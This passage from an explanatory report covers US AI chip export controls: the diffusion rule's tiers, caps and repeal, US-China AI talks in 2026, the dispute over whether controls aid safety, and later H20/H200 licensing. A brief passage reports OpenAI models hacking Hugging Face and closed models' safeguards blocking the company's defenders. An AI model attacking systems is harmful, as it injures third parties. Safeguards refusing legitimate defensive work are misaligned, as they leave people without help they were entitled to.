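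The other way was for a data-centre operator to apply to BIS for approval as a "validated end user", which involved a long review of its security and links to China. A company from the top tier could get a single approval to build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with at most 70,000 in the UAE. Those 70,000 would have exceeded the UAE's whole default cap, giving these operators an advantage over Emirati companies that relied on ordinary licences.

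Companies from the middle tier could also apply, but they needed a separate approval for each country. Each company's limit rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep an operator's computing power about 12 months behind that of the cluster needed to train the most advanced models. It expected the leading training cluster of 2026 to match about 320,000 H100s in computing power. A country could have several approved operators, each with its own limit, so the cap of 50,000 applied mainly to buyers without this approval.

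| Route for a middle-tier country | Limit applies to | TPP | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders | Each buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | The whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | The whole country, 2025–2027 | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, early 2025 | Each company in each country | 633 million | 40,000 |
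| Approved national operator, 2027 | Each company in each country | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. About 32,500 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could do that much work in 90 days. By default, BIS would refuse licences for destinations outside the top tier, although companies from top-tier countries could store their own models in most of the world if they met its security requirements. Weights trained abroad on controlled chips needed a licence too. According to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on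 model weights in American law.

People abroad could still use the models over the internet, because the rule restricted only where the weights were stored. It also exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and any closed model no more capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when one at least as good was free. As open models improved, the rule would have exempted more closed ones. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as an American company's best, the American company would no longer have needed a licence for its own.

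### What each camp got

Most of BIS's reasons for the worldwide licence would have appealed to hawks. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions, and it wanted to see where large shipments were going. The requirement that American companies keep half their compute at home would also have kept the largest clusters under American jurisdiction.

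Safety advocates could also find their own argument in the rule. BIS wrote that releasing the technology in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world. It justified the control on weights partly by the danger that terrorists would steal a model and then have permanent use of it. It also expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS gave these misuse risks much more attention than loss of control, though it did quote a presidential memorandum that warned of harm "even without malicious intent".

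The rule imposed no requirements on American developers at home. They could train models of any size without showing that the models were safe, and the limits on building abroad gave them a reason to build more in the United States. The rule would have delayed developers in the middle tier by about a year, which would have helped safety advocates who wanted fewer companies at the frontier but not those who wanted American companies to slow down.

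For supporters of leverage, the rule included assurances that could double a country's cap and security conditions for approved operators. CEPA traces the rule to the G42 deal, in which Washington first exchanged chips for such promises. A middle-tier government that wanted more compute would have had a strong reason to keep Chinese companies away from its data centres. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage in deals between governments.

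### Supporters and opponents

Views of the rule in Congress depended little on party. Members whose main concern was China tended to support it, while those responsible for commerce tended to oppose it. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reports that the leaders of the House select committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the Commerce Department in favour of the rule before its release. The leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, warned against "draconian restrictions" that would help China.

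Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out data centres around the world, wrote that it would hand most of the global market for AI chips to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security requirements, but in February 2025 he asked the new administration to remove the caps on middle-tier countries because he feared customers there would turn to China.

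Anthropic publicly supported the rule that April. It wanted to make smuggling harder by lowering the limit on small orders, and it wanted more money for enforcement. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips through agreements between governments. Its leaders were concerned about security and safety, and the company may also have had a commercial interest, since the caps would have limited the compute available to possible foreign rivals.

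Many European governments were angry, and one European official texted Semafor "W.T.F." Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although goods normally move freely within the union. Poland and Estonia, both NATO members, were in the same tier as countries with no American security guarantee.

Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security told Semafor that the incoming administration was unlikely to repeal the rule completely. This was a sensible guess in January, since Trump's circle included many China hawks.

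### The repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply and before the public comment period had closed, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement.

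BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day. The first alerted companies to the legal risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that this guidance relied on General Prohibition 10, the part of the export rules that bars people from dealing in goods they know are connected to a violation. The second warned of possible penalties for allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models. The third advised American companies on how to prevent chips from being diverted. All three addressed hawks' concerns about China, but none replaced the controls on weights or the staged release of large clusters.

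In the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a lawyer compares the repeal to getting rid of a toaster before buying a new one. The lawyer points out that once BIS formally removed the rule, no export control would restrict companies from renting out computing power over the internet.

### The Gulf deals

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, beginning a Gulf tour that included several AI deals. G42 agreed with OpenAI to build "Stargate UAE", a 1-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi. PubAffairs Bruxelles lists the project among the Emirates' gains as the controls eased.

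A one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 H100s if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. That is 14 times the UAE's default cap under the old rule and more than twice what a single approved Emirati operator could have had in 2027. Under the rule's 7% limit, an American operator would have needed about 10 million H100s worldwide to put that many in the UAE.

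The new administration wanted leverage as much as Biden's had, but it preferred to bargain with one government at a time. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that Trump signed an order in July 2025 to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", a package of chips, models and software. CEPA noted that it was unclear whether the Gulf buyers would face security conditions as strict as those Biden had placed on G42.

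The American Security Project, a think tank, doubted that BIS could enforce such conditions, because the bureau had lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025. The think tank also said that reported business deals between Gulf leaders and the Trump family might be hindering a full review of the security risks.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS could not repeal the diffusion rule by announcement, so the rule remained law while the agency declined to enforce it. This made exporters uncomfortable. Felice Laird, a former Commerce official who advises companies on trade rules, said, "Either fix it or don't," at a meeting covered in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear, Industry Officials Say* (2025). She said she would advise clients to follow the rules as published.

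BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to an earlier official notice, BIS meant to rescind only parts of the diffusion rule and add a more streamlined framework for exports.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO to examine the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May 2026, found that the diffusion rule was still in effect and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have sent to Congress. Congress can use a special procedure to overturn new rules that agencies send it. The department replied that it had only announced the start of a process.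 GAO accepted this for the planned repeal, but not for the order to enforcement staff, which had already freed companies from their obligations. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted that BIS had not indicated whether it would submit the announcement to Congress.

BIS finally withdrew most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. The parts it removed included the country caps, the small-order exception, the validated data-centre operator system and the control on model weights, according to the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Morrison Foerster add that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturers and its worldwide authority over chips made abroad with American technology.

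The same document introduced the limit on renting compute to Chinese companies, which closed much of the gap left by the repeal. It also required licences for AI chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury's leaders had been the main opponents of the original controls four years earlier.

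### Why the rule failed

The timing made the diffusion rule easy to repeal. Biden's officials finished it in their last days in office and left their successors to enforce it. Winter-Levy had predicted a month earlier that an announcement that late would have little effect. If BIS had issued the rule in early 2024, companies would have applied for approval and some governments would have given assurances, so a new administration would have had more to undo. But the timing does not explain why Trump's officials wanted to repeal the rule. They kept Biden's older controls on China.

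They objected mainly to the harm to allies and sellers, some of which was avoidable. BIS could have put all of the European Union and NATO in the top tier without giving China an obvious new route to chips. The uniform cap was also too broad. Most middle-tier countries had no plans for anything close to 50,000 H100s, so the cap would have constrained buyers in only a few places, such as the Gulf, while offending governments everywhere else.

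Nobody can say how well the rule would have worked, because BIS dropped it before the caps applied to anyone. The exception for small orders was open to abuse, and BIS would have had to track chips in more than a hundred countries with a licensing staff that had barely grown in a decade. But the fear of leakage through third countries was reasonable, since all five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 had been in the middle tier.

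The hawks therefore regained a narrower version of the controls they had lost, aimed at the countries BIS considered riskiest. Safety advocates regained much less, since no American export rule now limits the size of the clusters that non-Chinese companies can build abroad, and developers can send the weights of their most powerful models to most of the world without a licence.

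## Whether the controls make AI safer, a dispute from 2025 on

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $6 million, far less than people assumed American companies were spending. Nvidia's shares lost about 17% of their value, and many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

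Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. It accepts that the controls leave Chinese companies with less compute, but argues that DeepSeek worked around the shortage by managing memory better and training on synthetic (software-generated) data. During the Cold War, hardware determined almost all of a computer's power, so a government could hold a rival back by withholding hardware. AI developers can now also improve their models through better algorithms, which chip controls cannot block.

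Amodei replied to the critics in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published about a week after R1. He wrote that DeepSeek's models made the controls "even more existentially important". He first argued that V3's low training cost was in line with ordinary progress. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, and he judged V3 to be weaker, by a margin that would halve the training cost. By his estimates, a model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as Sonnet (4 × 2), and DeepSeek had done no better than that.

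R1 probably cost little more than V3. DeepSeek made it from V3 by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Amodei said that using this method to teach reasoning was so new that any company with a strong base model could make large gains for about a million dollars. He expected these cheap gains to end as companies raised their spending on the method to hundreds of millions.

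He also denied that efficiency makes chips matter less, arguing that companies put the savings into larger models. A discovery that halves the compute a model needs helps every developer who learns of it, so a company with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective compute.

DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion, so it was not especially short of them. Amodei warned that nobody could be certain of the figure. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek could have bought many of its chips legally, including any H800s it received before the October 2023 rule. In that case, R1 is mostly evidence about a gap that BIS had already closed, and weak evidence about the tighter rules that followed.

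Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. In his view, if China got millions of chips, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses than the United States would. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make that lead permanent by using AI to build better AI.

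This is a hawk's argument, although it comes from the head of a company that safety advocates founded. Amodei doesn't promise in the essay that anyone would use the lead to make AI safer. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up his position as a preference for living under all-powerful American-owned AI. His company also competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial reason to want it short of chips. In a footnote he says that the aim is to deny China military dominance and that everyone should share AI's benefits in science and medicine. But the same chips serve both purposes, and he doesn't explain how a government could block the military use without blocking the others.

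### How much time a lead is worth

The safety case also depends on the claim that the controls make caution easier. Researchers cannot yet reliably make a very capable system do what its makers intend, and they want to study each generation before anyone builds the next. A government that fears losing the race is unlikely to make its companies wait. But if the nearest foreign rival is two years behind, the government can require a year of testing and its companies will still be ahead. The controls also delay the rival's own dangerous systems, which gives governments time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for engineered diseases.

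A simple model gives an idea of how much time is at stake. Suppose that a developer's progress depends only on its compute, that the leader always has *A* times as much as the follower, and that both multiply their compute by *g* each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lead in years = log *A* ÷ log *g*.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year, so four is a reasonable value for *g*. A tenfold advantage is then worth

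log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

If chip sales cut the compute advantage to fivefold, the lead falls to about 1.2 years. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so each halving of the advantage shortens the lead by six months, whether the advantage falls from 100-fold to 50-fold or from tenfold to fivefold.

| Compute advantage | Lead if compute doubles each year | Lead if it grows 4 times | Lead if it grows 16 times |
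| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.25 years |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

The last column roughly accounts for better algorithms, which the model otherwise leaves out. Amodei's fourfold figure refers to falling costs, while the model's refers to growth in compute. If all of his figure came from better algorithms, and Chinese developers learned of them at once, both sides' effective compute would grow 4 × 4 = 16 times a year. A tenfold advantage in chips would then give a lead of only ten months. Secrecy would lengthen the lead, because Chinese developers would have to discover the algorithms themselves.

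The model also treats each country as one developer. If China has a tenth of America's compute and puts all of it into one project, while five American companies split America's compute equally, each American company has only twice the compute of the Chinese project and a lead of six months. China might also steal a finished model, which would eliminate the lead however few chips China had.

Other omitted factors could make the lead longer. Companies need chips for experiments as well as for training their final models, so a shortage may slow the discovery of new algorithms. And if AI systems take over much of the research, the side that can run more of them may pull further ahead each month, as Amodei hopes.

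Whether the controls make AI safer depends largely on whether the danger comes from falling behind a rival or from anyone reaching a fixed level of ability. Amodei is right that efficiency gains leave the ratio between two developers unchanged. But suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could help terrorists make a pathogen. Training it would take about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. If the computation required fell fourfold each year, about 2,000 would be enough two years later. The controls can delay a well-funded buyer from reaching that level, but they cannot prevent it permanently.

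### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

No export control requires an American developer to use the extra time for testing. The developer might use it to build the next model sooner, and a government might see any delay as a waste of its advantage.

President Trump's remarks before and during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 support this objection. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, whereas the safety case for the controls assumes that leadership gives the United States room to adopt them.

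Supporters can point to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the UN Security Council that week that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But a long lead over China doesn't help a company slow down if its closest rival is also American.

A better reply is that a lead lets the government decide later to use it for safety. Congress could pass a law on testing within a few months if a serious accident changed its mind, but it could not create a two-year lead in that time. The value of this option depends on how likely the government is to change course. If the chance is one in five, and the government would then use all of a 20-month lead for safety, the lead is worth about four months of expected safety work. A fair comparison also has to subtract any harm that the controls do to the chances of an agreement with China.

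### Rivalry and the chance of a joint slowdown

In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, uses this warning against him. It argues that the controls have turned competition between companies into a contest between states, in which each government believes that the first to build human-level AI will dominate the other. A government that thought it was losing might attack its rival's data centres. China might also move sooner against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips.

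According to the essay, American policy has also blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. Chinese academics and safety researchers took part in a 2025 meeting in Singapore that drew up shared priorities for safety research, but no leading Chinese AI company did. The essay doesn't show that the companies stayed away because of the controls.

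Some safety advocates want to ease the controls for a related reason. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may be close, the only adequate response is for every country to pause, which would require countries to trust one another. They also doubt that China would agree to stop while it was behind. The United States would have to wait for China to catch up or give up some of its own capabilities, and a larger American lead would make either option harder to accept. With the tenfold advantage in the model above, the United States would have to wait about 20 months for China to catch up. These advocates suggest that the superpowers signed their nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

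*Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that a country can restrict chip exports and cooperate on safety at the same time, partly because different institutions handle each. Chinese researchers may distrust an American who designs export controls but still work with a group that only tests models. The essay compares this with nuclear policy, in which governments try to stop the spread of weapons and also share advice on reactor safety and waste. It ranks combining controls with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone last, but acknowledges that controls hamper engagement somewhat.

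Another argument for keeping the controls until a deal is in sight is that they give the United States bargaining power. China wants American chips, and if the United States had already sold them, it would have less to offer in return for inspections. This argument works only if Washington is willing to trade chips for inspections, which most hawks would oppose.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

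The talks of 2026 give some evidence about whether controls and cooperation are compatible. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two governments met in New York in September for their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

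Roytburg reports that loosening those controls was among Xi's main requests that week. Trump's government announced no such concession, yet China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained what would count as an incident.

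On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, BIS announced its limits on renting compute to Chinese companies. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

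The presidents met anyway. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement. On 24 November China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 to retaliate for chip controls, so it could have retaliated again by letting the suspension lapse.

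The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) quotes two Chinese researchers on this restraint. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the wider trade truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next step went further. Zhou Mi of a commerce ministry research body said China was being patient while American agencies with "different practices" decided what they wanted. Neither described the controls as an obstacle to talks about AI. After the May summit, Fudan's AI governance centre had called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University, 2026).

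So the two governments can restrict chips and talk about safety in the same week, and the strongest form of the rivalry objection is wrong. A weaker form still holds, because a joint slowdown would require both sides to give up a great deal of ability, which an alert channel does not. China also had other reasons to avoid a quarrel, including a party congress in 2027 at which Xi is expected to seek a fourth term. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, said Trump's public support for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reassured Beijing because it showed that Trump believed in selling technology to China. If Beijing cooperated partly because it expected looser controls, its cooperation doesn't show how it would treat a government that was certain to keep them.

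Some American hawks had the opposite worry, that Trump would offer to trade away the new restrictions in Shenzhen, according to New York Times reporting relayed by IANS in *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). A safety advocate might have welcomed such a trade if Trump had got inspections of Chinese data centres in return.

### Chips that nobody outside China can govern

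Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators broadly agree that further restrictions will push their companies to become self-sufficient. Chipmakers and Treasury officials had long used this argument to defend American sales and influence. The safety version of the argument is that Chinese self-sufficiency would reduce American oversight. The US government can require American companies to track the chips they sell or check what customers do with rented clusters, but it has no such power over Huawei chips in Chinese data centres.

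How soon this matters depends on how fast Chinese production grows. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". The Cairo Review essay notes that some supporters of the controls expect to wait a decade for a clear advantage, and it argues that China's own industry will have advanced greatly by then. The evidence as of late 2026 partly supports both views. China had decided to replace foreign suppliers well before 2022, so the controls can be blamed only for speeding up that effort.

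Selling chips does not by itself produce oversight either. A Chinese company that owned a million Nvidia chips could train whatever it liked unless the sale came with inspections or working controls built into the chips. To limit training by treaty, the United States would have to arrange inspections inside China no matter who made the chips. The objection is therefore stronger against an unconditional ban than against sales on strict terms.

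*Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests a compromise in which Chinese companies could not buy the chips but would have broad access to them over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous work. The chips' owner could cut off a customer. The essay concedes that China would probably find this arrangement condescending. It also questions whether safety currently requires limits on Chinese models, on the grounds that they are well below a dangerous level.

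BIS instead restricted large chip rentals in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. For hawks, the rule closed a large gap, but the gain is less clear for safety advocates, because outsiders can monitor and switch off rented chips more easily than the rest of China's supply.

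### Whether American developers are safer

The case for concentrating AI in American hands is stronger if American companies are more careful. The Cairo Review essay acknowledges that Chinese companies released some models without the guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that Anthropic and others consider important. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so it cannot withdraw a model after finding a fault. But the essay reports that Anthropic had apparently tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and found that they did not pose these misuse risks at the time.

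American companies have had serious failures of their own. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They used an open Chinese model to fight off the attack. One incident is too little evidence to rank the two countries' developers, but it counts against the argument that AI is safer under American control, and it suggests that safeguards can hinder defenders too.

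Supporters can answer with the earlier calculation that fewer developers of a dangerous system mean fewer chances of a catastrophe, even if American developers are no better than Chinese ones. But this would justify closing American laboratories as readily as restricting Chinese ones. To explain why the limits should fall on China, a safety advocate also needs a political judgement, such as the view that courts, elections and a free press make American companies easier to correct. Amodei makes such a judgement when he writes that he doesn't regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries but objects to the government they answer to.

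People outside the United States often see the judgement as self-serving. The researcher Zilan Qian argued in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* that the label damages safety work in China. She described American researchers who assumed that Chinese colleagues would help them with research on the controls, and quoted the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her, accepts her advice about how to talk to Chinese researchers and disputes only her conclusion. It also calls it condescending to think that Chinese companies would take no precautions without Western help.

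Governments have made a similar complaint. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan had recently joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If the controls come to look like a way to protect a rich country's monopoly, China will find it easier to recruit members, and any later safety agreement may have to reconcile two blocs.

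### Chips as a non-proliferation problem

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different purpose for the controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced chips with the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb. They argue that governments should know where the chips are and keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. They recommend stricter licensing, better enforcement against smuggling and security features built into the chips.

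Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect controls to settle the contest with China. They think that if either superpower tried to build superintelligence and dominate the other, its rival would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by striking data centres. They call this balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The Cairo Review essay cites such attacks as a reason to end the race, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of them will deter both sides from a reckless bid. On either view, Amodei's plan to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one looks dangerous, because China would have the strongest reason to attack just before the plan succeeded.

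Framing the controls as non-proliferation appeals to an interest that Washington and Beijing share, since neither wants terrorists to have an AI system that can design a pathogen. China could in principle help to track chips under such a scheme, but it has no reason to do so under a policy designed to weaken it. The analogy with nuclear weapons is limited because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls fourfold a year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Chips also have millions of ordinary uses, and inspectors cannot tell from a chip what its owner intends to do with it.

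For this reason, Chatham House suggests adding other layers to the hardware controls. The United States and its partners would limit training above certain amounts of compute, restrict who can query powerful models and at what scale, and verify the customers of cloud companies. A buyer could probably get around one of these measures, but getting around all of them would be much harder. The proposal depends on allied governments enforcing the same rules, and Chatham House itself complains that American policy has been too erratic for them to follow.

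### Where the safety organisations stand

Anthropic supports strict controls and also wants agreements that include China. In his 2025 essay, Amodei called for a ban on the H20. In September 2026 he told the Security Council that "no leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." He proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global alert system.

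RAND works on export controls, while METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, lead much of the engagement with Chinese developers. Some institutions do both. The Cairo Review essay counts Anthropic and RAND among the main supporters of using compute to govern AI, and people from both attended the Singapore meeting. According to the essay, most of the safety community, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, favours working with Chinese organisations.

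The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned with loss of control, wants an international halt. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training and supervises large clusters of chips. The limits would apply to American companies as well as Chinese ones. Those who argue on safety grounds for selling China more chips have mostly been individual writers, and several of them want a halt too. They disagree with supporters of the controls about whether China is more likely to agree to a halt if it has the chips or if it still needs them.

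## From ban to paid licence, April 2025 to mid-2026

The Trump administration tightened the controls on China before it loosened them. On 9 April 2025, a month before announcing the repeal of the diffusion rule, it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below every published threshold, so BIS used its power to impose a licence requirement on a particular product by notifying the company that makes it. The notice also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia told investors that officials were worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company stopped selling the H20 to China and wrote off several billion dollars of inventory.

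Over the next nine months, the administration reversed its ban on selling the H20 to China, and then its ban on a chip with almost seven times the processing power. It asked for a share of the revenue both times, but China's government held back most of the sales.

### The H20 and the 15% payment

In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay critical of both countries' policies, attributes the reversal to Huang, who lobbied the President in person and argued that America was better off with China depending on American chips than going without them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also said the chips were part of a trade deal under which China resumed sales of rare-earth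 magnets. These two explanations are hard to reconcile, because if the sales strengthened America, China shouldn't have had to give up anything to get them.

Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that the decision was "a strategic misstep". The H20 was slow at training models but good at running them, which had become more important once reasoning models such as R1 began writing at length before each answer. A Chinese company could serve its customers with H20s and keep its better chips for training.

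In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales in China. The deal covered the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. At the end of the month Nvidia told investors that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, and that the government had not published any rule requiring the payment.

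By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July to ask whether the H20 contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off, which Nvidia denied. According to an essay in Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark about addiction so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20. In China, talk of addiction recalls the opium that Britain forced on the country in the nineteenth century. According to the essay, the regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later, although Chinese companies ordered some Nvidia products in 2026.

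Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15% share of that would have been at most $7.5 million.

### Trump offers the H200

Trump met Xi in South Korea that October. According to ABC News, he said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

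This was a much larger concession than the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same:

15,800 ÷ 2,370 ≈ 6.7 times the H20's.

It is also more than three times the 4,800 threshold above which BIS had since 2023 applied a presumption of denial to sales to China.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule still requires a licence for every sale. It moves a chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The manufacturers' published specifications give these results:

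| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, about 70% over the limit. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900, less than half a percent under the limit. BIS apparently set the limit just above the MI325X. Nvidia's H200 could have been a third faster and still qualified.

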